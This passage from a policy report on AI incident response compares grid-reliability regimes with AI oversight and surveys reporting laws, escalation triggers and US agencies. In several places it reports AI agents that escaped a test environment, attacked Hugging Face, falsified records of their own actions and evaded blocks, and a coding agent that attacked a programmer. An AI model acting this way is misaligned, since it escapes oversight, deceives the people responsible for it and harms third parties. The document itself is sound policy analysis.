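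Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. NERC still drafts the standards, and the industry votes on them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then approves a standard or sends it back, and it can tell NERC to fix a problem but does not write the text itself. FERC's *Order No. 713-A* (2009), for example, approved a standard on relieving overloaded lines and directed NERC to change parts of it. The first mandatory standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. FERC later approved rules, described in its *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Interconnection Reliability Operating Limits* (2011), to ensure that coordinators have the data they need and act promptly on it.

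This arrangement suits a federation unusually well. States may keep their own reliability rules if these don't conflict with the federal standards. The federal standards also bind the main Texas grid, even though it is largely free of FERC's control over electricity prices. Canadian provinces decide whether to adopt NERC's standards. Québec's energy regulator adopted IRO-001 in June 2017 and enforces it there. Companies in Québec and New York therefore have the same duty to follow instructions, although neither country's government can give orders in the other.

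An industry that writes its own rules may make them lenient. Investigators of the 2003 blackout blamed the vagueness of NERC's policies partly on the companies that had drafted and voted on them. FERC's review reduces that risk but adds time. After a freeze in 2011 forced Texas to cut off customers, federal staff recommended that power plants prepare for winter. A standard requiring plants to have cold weather plans did not take effect until April 2023. A similar delay would leave AI rules many generations of models out of date.

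### February 2021: orders that saved the Texas grid

Two years before that standard took effect, extreme cold hit Texas again. Power plants froze or ran short of natural gas as people turned up their heating. ERCOT, which runs the grid serving about 90 percent of the state's electricity demand, declared the first stage of an emergency at 12:15 a.m. on February 15. According to NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, a joint inquiry with FERC, ERCOT ordered utilities to cut off 1,000 megawatts at 1:20 a.m. and another 1,000 soon afterward.

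Plants kept failing, and the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz, which starts a nine-minute timer in relays on many generators. If the timer had run out, the relays could have disconnected about 17,000 megawatts of generation and possibly blacked out the whole grid. ERCOT ordered further power cuts, and the frequency rose back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

Automatic load shedding was set to start at 59.3 hertz, but the frequency fell only to 59.302, so it never started. The generators' timers covered a frequency range in which no device would cut demand, so demand cuts depended on operators giving orders and utilities carrying them out. The inquiry later recommended coordinating the timer settings with the load-shedding settings.

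ERCOT's power cuts peaked at 20,000 megawatts that evening and continued for nearly three days. FERC's *Final Report on February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* calls them the largest manually controlled load shedding in American history. More than 4.5 million people lost power, and at least 210 died, most of them because of the outages.

Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts so that nobody went without power for long. But they had to spare hospitals and other critical customers, and hold back at least a quarter of demand for automatic load shedding in case the frequency fell again, so they had too few circuits left to rotate. Some people therefore had no power for up to four days in freezing weather. The cuts also hit gas production and processing sites that nobody had marked as critical, which reduced the fuel supply to power plants by an amount the inquiry could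 not determine.

ERCOT had enough authority to respond and used it within minutes. The main failure was equipment. Freezing caused 44 percent of the plant outages and other failures across Texas and neighboring states, and fuel problems caused another 31 percent. Four-fifths of the freezing failures happened at temperatures the plants were supposedly designed to withstand. Operators also lacked a list of the gas sites their own plants depended on, which made things worse. Texas had had ten years to require better preparation, and a stricter rule beforehand would have helped more than giving an official more power that night.

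Isolation also hurt Texas, which could import only slightly more than 1,000 megawatts, while MISO drew nearly 13,000 from neighbors to the east. On February 16, MISO asked neighboring operators to let it send more power south across a congested boundary. They studied the request for 20 minutes and refused because their own lines might overload. Half an hour later, MISO ordered 700 megawatts of cuts, which lasted about two hours. The failed negotiation did little harm because MISO could order the cuts without its neighbors' agreement.

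### April 28, 2025: the wrong automatic defense

The Iberian blackout happened too fast for operators to stop it by giving orders. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes it to a rapid rise in voltage, the electrical pressure on the lines. In the half hour before the collapse, power twice swung back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage in Spain. The collapse followed soon after 12:32 p.m.

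| Time (CEST) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise quickly, as large solar and wind plants reduce output. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts. |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts begin to disconnect across several provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
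| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France fails. |

Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, because many of the plants had been absorbing reactive power, a component of alternating current that affects voltage. Generators are set to disconnect at high voltage to protect their equipment, according to NESO, Britain's system operator. Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed, and Digital Substation, a trade publication, counts at least ten disconnections that did not comply. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

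Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries but failed to stop the collapse. Its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, but the original problem was high voltage. Cutting demand can raise voltage further by lightening the load on the lines. Spain had shunt reactors, which could lower the voltage, but staff had to connect them by hand. About 58 percent of the reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and staff had no time to connect the rest.

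The grid failed mainly because of equipment and rules made years earlier, and an official with more authority could not have saved it in those last 22 seconds. Spanish rules let the main grid run at up to 435 kilovolts, close to or at the level where generators could disconnect, and did not require wind and solar plants to adjust to changes in voltage. A secondary problem was that operators could not see most of the small rooftop solar systems that also dropped out.

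### Conditions for acting without asking

The relays, the Texas orders and the reliability coordinators all depend on authority delegated in advance. The three blackouts suggest when it is reasonable to give a person or a device that authority.

The trigger has to be something people can measure quickly, without agreeing on the cause. A relay set to 59.3 hertz cuts off customers when the grid's frequency falls to that level, whether a plant froze, a line fell or a hacker disconnected a generator, so the response doesn't wait for an investigation. The trigger also has to measure the right thing, over a short enough period. Europe's official incident scale counts high voltage only after it has lasted more than 30 seconds. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026) records that high voltage in Spain lasted 16 seconds before the grid collapsed.

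Actions agreed in advance must also have been tested under realistic conditions. Texas utilities could cut demand quickly, but their plans did not work for outages lasting days. After the Iberian blackout, the expert panel recommended joint drills for grid companies and power producers, and realistic tests, at least every three years, of whether plants can restart without outside power.

A false alarm should do only limited harm that someone can undo. The first automatic step in Texas would have cut off only 5 percent of demand, and operators could have restored it once the frequency recovered. That limit is a large part of why society can accept a device that acts on a frequency reading alone. The harm is no longer limited if power stays off too long, as outages in Texas did for people in freezing homes.

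Operators also need protection if they act in good faith. Cutting off a city can cost millions of dollars, and if it works, nobody sees the blackout it prevented. The investigators of the 2003 blackout recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines. But protection can go too far. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, so people harmed in the 2021 storm could not sue it for damages. Protecting only people who follow an approved procedure would preserve more accountability.

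Finally, somebody independent should review the decision. IRO-001 requires companies to keep voice recordings for 90 days and other records for a year so that auditors can check who ordered what and whether others complied. European law required an investigation of the Iberian blackout. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), experts from Austrian and Hungarian grid companies unaffected by the blackout led the 49-member panel. The panel took five months to produce its first account of the facts and almost eleven for its final report. That is acceptable for a review meant to improve the next response. However, the panel cannot make anyone follow its recommendations.

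### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI has no equivalent of grid frequency, which relays in Dallas and Houston measure as nearly the same number at the same moment. An AI agent's harm might appear as missing logins at a hospital, strange payments at a bank and heavy traffic at a cloud company, and nobody can combine those into one reliable figure. Frequency is also very hard to fake across a whole grid, whereas some of OpenAI's agents falsified records of their own actions.

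Engineers also know where power lines run, so investigators of the 2003 blackout could calculate that, just before 15:05, the grid would have survived any one of more than 800 separate failures. Nobody can draw up a similar list for an AI agent with internet access, because its possible routes change as it works. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained new routes each time they found a credential. They also found new channels after OpenAI blocked old ones, whereas a falling grid frequency does not adapt to protective relays.

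No organization monitors AI systems across companies the way a reliability coordinator monitors a power grid. In July 2026, OpenAI, Hugging Face and the cloud company Modal each held part of the evidence, and nobody had a duty to combine it. Grid companies also have a reason to cooperate because they share the consequences of a collapse, but an AI developer may be able to keep its own service running while its agent harms somebody else.

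These differences are a strong argument against a single national trigger for AI, but a weaker one against automatic triggers in general, because narrower signals may be enough for particular agents. Banks already decline payments above a set limit without first checking whether the customer made a mistake or a thief stole the card. A business could set a similar limit for a purchasing agent, and it would work equally well against a malfunction, a hijacking or a control incident.

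For the login agent, the signal could be the number of accounts it disables. The hospital's identity system could suspend the agent's administrator rights after the agent revokes 50 logins in ten minutes, or any one dispatcher's login. The number is only an example, but the hospital could test it before using the agent. A false alarm might let a former employee or an intruder keep access until a person checked. That could be serious, but it would affect one organization for a short time. A technician would also need a separate administrator account to restore the logins.

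Test runs are an even better candidate for automatic shutdown. On July 9, the run continued after OpenAI's controls had blocked an agent from reaching the internet. If a rule had ended the run at the first attempt and the alarm had been false, OpenAI would have lost some computing time, a small loss compared with cutting power to 5 percent of Texas.

Narrow limits can still miss harm spread across many agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged only about 25 recorded actions each over four and a half days, so they might never have reached a per-agent limit. To catch this pattern, someone would have to add up activity across agents, and across companies if the attack used several companies' systems.

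Automatic stops can also cause a cascade. The Spanish generators disconnected to avoid damage, and together they brought down the grid. If hundreds of hospitals set their systems to cut off the same AI service at the first sign of trouble, a brief fault could leave them all without it. Somebody would have to check those settings against one another, as NERC's standards require for important settings on the grid. The federal practices of October 2026 leave each AI operator to choose its own settings voluntarily, which is close to how the American grid operated in 2003.

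## When an incident justifies action: thresholds and reporting deadlines

A law on AI incidents needs several triggers, since an incident serious enough to report may not be serious enough to justify shutting down a product. A reporting trigger obliges someone to tell an authority what happened. An escalation trigger moves the matter to a higher level, as a level 3 rating does for a cyber incident under PPD-41. A coercion trigger permits someone to give orders or imposes restrictions directly, as Germany's infection figures did.

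Most of the triggers lawmakers have written for AI so far require only reporting. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the policy institute CSIS, none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains a shutdown provision.

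### Who has to report what

| Law | Event | Recipient | Deadline | What the recipient may then do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Review the report and pass it to other state bodies or the federal government |
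| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Nearly the same | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Review the report and pass it to other government bodies |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | Critical safety incident | State emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours for more urgent incidents | Enforce the act, which has no shutdown provision |
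| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Market regulator in the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Must take appropriate measures within seven days, which can include a recall |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Investigate; the European Commission has separate powers to seek restrictions |
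| CIRCIA (US), not yet in effect | Substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure organization | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Look for related attacks, warn others and offer help |

The EU is a partial exception to the pattern. Article 73 sets a deadline for the regulator as well as the company, but the regulator still has a week to act after receiving a report.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

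- someone gains access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

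Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The limits to actual harm were among several changes that legislators made to satisfy the bill's opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses almost identical definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with a law modeled largely on the other two, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

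OpenAI probably had to report the July attack on Hugging Face to California only if the deception category applied, because the attack killed nobody and nothing suggests that it caused $1 billion in damage. That category excludes behavior in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were being tested on hacking, not on whether they would deceive OpenAI, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exclusion applies.

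If the category did apply, a 15-day deadline counted from July 20, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, would have expired on August 4, more than three weeks after the attack ended. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on July 23, also after the attack ended. But OpenAI had found on July 5 that its agents controlled an internal software store. A 72-hour deadline for reporting that discovery would have expired on July 8, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. Requiring companies to report precursors could therefore help more than shortening the deadline for reporting harm.

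These state laws probably wouldn't cover the login agent, because they apply to companies that train frontier models, not to businesses that build products on them. The model's developer might have to report if it had lost control of the model and someone was hurt, but it might not know that any dispatch system had failed.

### The missing federal duty

Hospitals and other critical infrastructure organizations are supposed to report incidents under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. It later aimed for September 2026, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). The final rule reached the White House for review on October 1 and was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands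 Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

Even a finished rule might not cover the login agent. Organizations can already use CISA's new reporting form voluntarily, and on it they state whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A malfunction in software that the hospital chose to install fits none of these categories. Mascellino notes that commenters also asked CISA to narrow the proposed rule's scope. A narrower rule would probably leave out more unusual incidents.

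### Deadlines and fast incidents

A company could meet every deadline in the table and still tell the government nothing until the incident was over. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed millions of computers in 78 minutes, and a 72-hour deadline is about 55 times as long. Even a 24-hour deadline is nearly twice the time OpenAI's agents took to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several clusters.

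A company can send an early alert before it has analyzed the incident. The analysis itself takes time. NIST's workshop slides advise against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and a company that reports in the first hour may blame the wrong system. For the initial report, California's reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires only four things: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. An engineer could write that in minutes, and the law lets the developer amend it later. The hard part is deciding whether an event qualifies, which is a good reason to make the definition easier to apply.

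The required contents are also a poor guide for a responder, because none of the four items covers whether the agent is still running or who can turn it off. New York's act helps a little by requiring each large developer to register three contacts who must take inquiries from government, but it doesn't require any of them to answer overnight.

Penalties may be too small to change a company's behavior. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The penalties apply to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

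A developer operating nationally will soon have to report incidents to an emergency office in California, a financial regulator in New York and, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, both an emergency agency and the attorney general in Illinois. The California and New York offices may forward reports but do not have to. Both states also allow their offices to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of each federal report when they file it. California's law does not require this, so its emergency office could learn of an incident after the federal government did.

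### A test of escalation rules

Almost nobody has checked whether triggers for AI incidents catch the events they are meant to catch. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, built a set of escalation rules from existing AI laws and from practice in health, finance and nuclear safety, then tried them on ten incidents. The rules apply eight criteria in order:

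1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does an existing law exclude the domain, such as military use?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assess them together.
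5. Has recognized harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic (level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale)?
6. Does containment need international coordination?
7. Will permanent damage in one jurisdiction affect others?
8. Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or jurisdictions share?

An incident is labeled "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if it calls only for shared information or technical support, and "discard" otherwise.

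| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met an immediate trigger |
| Users of xAI's Grok make sexualized images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Chatbots contribute to psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when counted together |
| Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news | Escalate | Repeated pattern, cross-border and hard to reverse |
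| A pro-Russian network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Same |
| Researchers find an exposed database at Moltbook, an AI agent platform | Alert | Little harm, but a serious near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its work | Alert | Below the escalation threshold but relevant elsewhere |
| Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
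| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to warn police about a user who later commits a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause |

The fourth criterion made the biggest difference. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 nonconsensual images an hour, but a reviewer looking at one image at a time would not have escalated any of them. The login agent could escape notice in the same way if ten hospitals each reported a minor outage and nobody combined the reports. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires banks and other financial firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause.

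The coding agent case is the closest of the ten to a control incident, but nobody had identified the agent's operator or model, so nobody could say whether a developer had lost control of it, which would have met the third criterion. An unidentified agent may be more urgent than one whose developer has admitted losing control, because responders don't know where to send an order.

The test supports the idea of grouping incidents better than it supports these particular rules. The researchers wrote the rules, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they accept that other assessors might disagree. The image and chatbot incidents each scored level 3, not 4, in several categories of harm, and the severity scale has no method for adding categories together. Escalating them took judgment, and an official in a hurry might have judged differently. All ten incidents were already notable, so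 the test cannot show how often the rules would escalate a harmless one.

Gomez and colleagues argue that a trigger works only if the definitions and data behind it are sound. Existing severity scales, for example, have no level that describes emotional dependence, so a threshold based on them can miss it. The data are also scattered. A developer may see that someone has copied a model's weights but not how the thief uses them, while a victim sees the damage without knowing which model caused it. Pooling data from several developers would help with some incidents, but it would not have exposed the Russian influence campaign, which intelligence agencies, journalists and outside auditors uncovered without records from AI systems.

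Some harms also have no clear beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their use of ChatGPT. A threshold that is met every week is useless as an alarm. The researchers propose watching for an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud losses, but that requires a reliable baseline and a shared definition of what to count, neither of which exists yet across AI companies.

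### When stopping pays

An official with the power to stop an agent still has to decide how sure to be first. Let C be the cost of stopping it, L the loss that stopping would prevent if the alarm is true, and p the probability that it is true. Stopping pays on average when

p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

If C is $20 million and L is $1 billion, the threshold is 2 percent. An official who waits until the danger is more likely than not would act far too late.

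The threshold rises with delay, because a late stop prevents less. Suppose the preventable loss in this example halves every hour.

| Hours since the alarm | Loss still preventable | Probability needed to justify stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 2% |
| 1 | $500 million | 4% |
| 2 | $250 million | 8% |
| 4 | $62.5 million | 32% |
| 6 | $15.6 million | Stopping costs more than it saves |

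The probability of harm needed to justify stopping therefore rises while an official waits for better evidence. If investigators raise their estimate of p from 3 to 6 percent in two hours, the case for stopping is weaker than before, even though the danger looks more likely to be real.

Waiting can still be right if a quick check would settle the question. When p is 3 percent, stopping the agent immediately saves an average of $10 million after costs. If an hour's investigation could establish the truth with certainty, the official would stop the agent only when the alarm was true. Waiting would then save an average of $14.4 million, even though half the preventable loss from a true alarm would occur during that hour. In this example, stopping immediately is better than waiting only when p is above about 3.8 percent. Few real investigations are that quick or conclusive, so the advantage of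 waiting will usually be smaller.

Reversible partial measures can start much earlier. Suppose the login firm could block its agent from revoking accounts while leaving the rest of the product running. If that costs $1 million and prevents 60 percent of the loss, it pays at any probability above about 0.17 percent. A full shutdown would then cost another $19 million and prevent another $400 million in losses, so it would make sense only at a probability above 4.75 percent. A good partial measure therefore makes it easier to justify acting early, but harder to justify drastic action.

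Officials would struggle to supply the numbers for this calculation. Nobody has enough records of similar incidents to distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance, and those figures fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The loss is just as uncertain, especially if a small chance of an enormous disaster dominates the estimate. Estimating C and L before an incident is still useful because it shows roughly how much doubt is acceptable. An operator can then set a limit on revoked logins, for example, and adjust it after drills and false alarms.

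The person deciding whether to shut down a system may also not bear all the costs of that decision. Suppose the login firm would lose $20 million by stopping its agent and expects to pay only $50 million of the $1 billion loss. It would save money by stopping the agent only if the probability of that loss were above 40 percent, whereas the threshold would be 2 percent if it counted everyone's losses. An official has an incentive to act too early, because a shutdown costs the official's agency almost nothing. Making the government compensate companies for some mistaken orders would encourage caution, but too generous a rule could discourage necessary orders.

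A low threshold also produces many false alarms. If officials always stopped an agent when p was just above 2 percent, about 49 of every 50 stops would be mistakes. The policy could still do more good than harm on average, but the companies affected would see mainly the mistakes, and some would look for ways to delay or avoid the next order. A study of American tornado warnings found more deaths in areas with more false alarms, which suggests that people there were less willing to take shelter. A company has less freedom to ignore a binding order than a resident has to ignore a tornado warning, but officials still depend on its engineers for honest information.

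### Harm, capability or behavior

A harm trigger is the easiest to defend in court because the harm has already happened, but it is also the slowest. Suppose a patient dies while the login agent has a county's dispatch system offline. Doctors and lawyers might need months to decide whether the delayed dispatch caused the death, so a trigger that required a death caused by AI could not help during the outage. A large numerical threshold can also miss widespread harm. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users but stays below both of SB 53's catastrophic thresholds.

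Financial regulators use a more practical harm trigger. The EU's rules for financial firms measure disruption in several ways, including whether an incident affects more than 10 percent of users, lasts more than 24 hours or reaches at least two member states. An official can check most of these without deciding who is to blame, although a 24-hour test would again be too slow for the login agent.

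A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, even if the model hasn't done it yet. It can justify precautions before any damage occurs, which is particularly attractive if the harm might be irreversible. CSIS describes how officials became more concerned about frontier models in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. But defenders need the same abilities. After the July attack, Hugging Face investigated with an open-weight model because commercial models refused to help. A rule that shut down every model able to analyze a cyberattack could have deprived Hugging Face of that model. A capability trigger would also miss the login agent, which could do great damage with a fairly ordinary model and administrator rights.

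A behavior trigger depends on what an agent does, such as disabling a monitor, copying itself or using credentials it was not given. It can work before anyone suffers harm, and it applies however advanced the model is. It is hard to apply to testing, where developers deliberately give agents opportunities to misbehave. A law that required a shutdown every time an agent tried to escape from a test would punish the companies that test most thoroughly. SB 53 partly avoids this with its exception for evaluations. But the July attack began in an evaluation and reached a real company, so such an exception needs to end when an agent leaves the test environment. A company can detect this from its own network records without first establishing what the agent was trying to achieve.

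## Who would take charge of an AI incident in the United States now

No public US law or presidential order names a lead agency for AI incidents. If the login agent failed tomorrow, officials would probably fall back on PPD-41, the 2016 directive on cyber incidents. The FBI would investigate, CISA would help the hospitals, and the login firm would decide when to turn off its agent.

This is partly deliberate. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by Raunak and Cihon, called for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine", with NIST leading the work. Using one system for both kinds of emergency makes sense, because a hospital whose logins stop working may not know whether AI caused the problem. But PPD-41 was written for incidents in which the company at the center is the victim, not the cause of the harm.

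### What each federal body can do

| Body | Whom it can order | Whom it can advise or help | What information it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI center | Nobody | Developers and other agencies | Access to models, from developers that agree to give it |
| CISA | Federal civilian agencies | Any victim that asks | Mostly voluntary incident reports |
| FBI | Nobody on its own authority, though a judge can let it search or alter computers | Victims of suspected crimes | Complaints, and records it obtains through legal process |
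| NSA | Operators of military and intelligence systems | Defense companies and other agencies | Intelligence, and early access to models from developers that agree |
| Treasury's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Nobody | Software makers and infrastructure operators | Voluntary reports of software flaws |
| Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force | Nobody, judging by its public mandate | The president and federal agencies | Whatever developers and others choose to share |

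The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) probably knows more about how AI models behave than any other civilian agency, but nobody has to follow its advice. It is part of NIST and started as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and its present name reflects an executive order of September 29, 2026. NASA is revising its publications to use the new term under the same order, according to its updated version of Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024).

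The center mostly tests models and writes guidance. NIST lists the center's evaluations of Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. In November the center requested comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what people could do without it (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). It also runs TRAINS, a taskforce of experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health (NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*). TRAINS may be the closest thing the government has to a team that could read an agent's logs during an emergency, but its job is to test models for national security risks.

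The center also depends on a commerce secretary's support. In June, the House Science Committee (2026) drafted a bill that would write a similar center into law under yet another name. Permanence would help it keep staff and plan for incidents, even without the power to give orders.

CISA is in nearly the opposite position, with long-standing contacts at hospitals and utilities but less expertise in AI models. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to treat AI as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. Developers would then qualify for more federal services and have a regular contact in government. In July, such a contact might have connected Hugging Face's evidence with OpenAI's earlier alerts, but only if OpenAI had shared those alerts.

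The FBI needs to suspect a crime. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer. That wording fits a person who uses an agent to attack a target better than it fits the July attack, and most offenses under the main computer crime statute require intent or knowledge. The FBI can therefore treat a break-in as a crime while the intruder is unknown, but it might lose its grounds for a warrant once the evidence points to a malfunction.

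A 2022 presidential memorandum lets the NSA issue binding directives to operators of national security systems. It has no such power over hospitals or AI developers. The June order also made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which AI models have hacking abilities dangerous enough to need special handling.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 30 or 60 days for most of its tasks. CISA had to issue directives to strengthen civilian federal systems and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

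The order also created a voluntary process for examining new models. The NSA's director designates a model as a "covered frontier model" if it passes a threshold on classified tests of its cyber abilities. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing.

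These are all precautions. They could make an incident less likely, and a rural hospital with better tools might notice one sooner, but the order doesn't designate anyone to act once an AI system is causing harm. The order also might not have applied to the model behind most of the July damage, because that was a research model still in testing and the access period comes shortly before release. The login agent, which needs no particular skill at hacking, would probably fall outside the covered category.

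The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps: developers can decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find some risks, and the order provides no new money. The Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

The framework for voluntary access was due on August 1. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted on October 13 that the administration had still not published it, and called the result a de facto licensing system. If that description is right, the government may have more influence during an incident than the order suggests. A developer that wants a quick review of its next model has a good reason to cooperate when an official calls about the current one. But this influence is unreliable because it doesn't work on a firm with no model awaiting review, such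 as the login firm. It also leaves a company that thinks an official is wrong with no order to challenge in court.

The government has firmer control over AI that it uses itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of June 5 requires AI systems adopted by national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Because the government deploys these systems, it can switch them off without needing power over anyone else. That month, the administration also used separate national security powers to order Anthropic to restrict access to its models.

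### The White House task force

On October 4, after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Its job is to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). This is an even looser task than coordinating a response to an incident.

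The task force is also supposed to carry out an accord between the White House and six leading developers. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may let industry leaders create a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. NERC, a precedent for such a body, drafts the power grid's reliability standards but could not enforce them until Congress gave federal regulators a role. Without similar backing, an AI body might write good response procedures but be unable to make a reluctant member follow them.

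At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That report would be a natural place to propose a lead agency.

So far the task force has given more attention to reporting. On November 12 its vice chair, Emil Michael, who leads technology at the Defense Department, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. Members also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed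 their agents' escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after outside researchers had found them. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats is due to expire in December 2026. If it lapses, a company's lawyers may delay a warning that another company needs to identify an agent, and detection and attribution would both take longer.

CISA's absence from the task force could cause similar delays. Experts told Geller (2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*) that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators without the agency. PPD-41 still makes CISA the lead for helping victims. The White House has therefore put its contacts with developers in one group and left its contacts with hospitals and utilities in another, much like the split between OpenAI and Hugging Face in July. The two groups can talk to each other,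 but someone would have to arrange that during an incident.

### What a state can do

State officials have some powers that federal officials lack. California's are particularly relevant because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. The state's emergency office receives developers' incident reports and runs its cybersecurity center, so its staff could start helping victims as soon as a report arrived. In New York, reports will go to a financial regulator, which would have to call in someone else to help victims.

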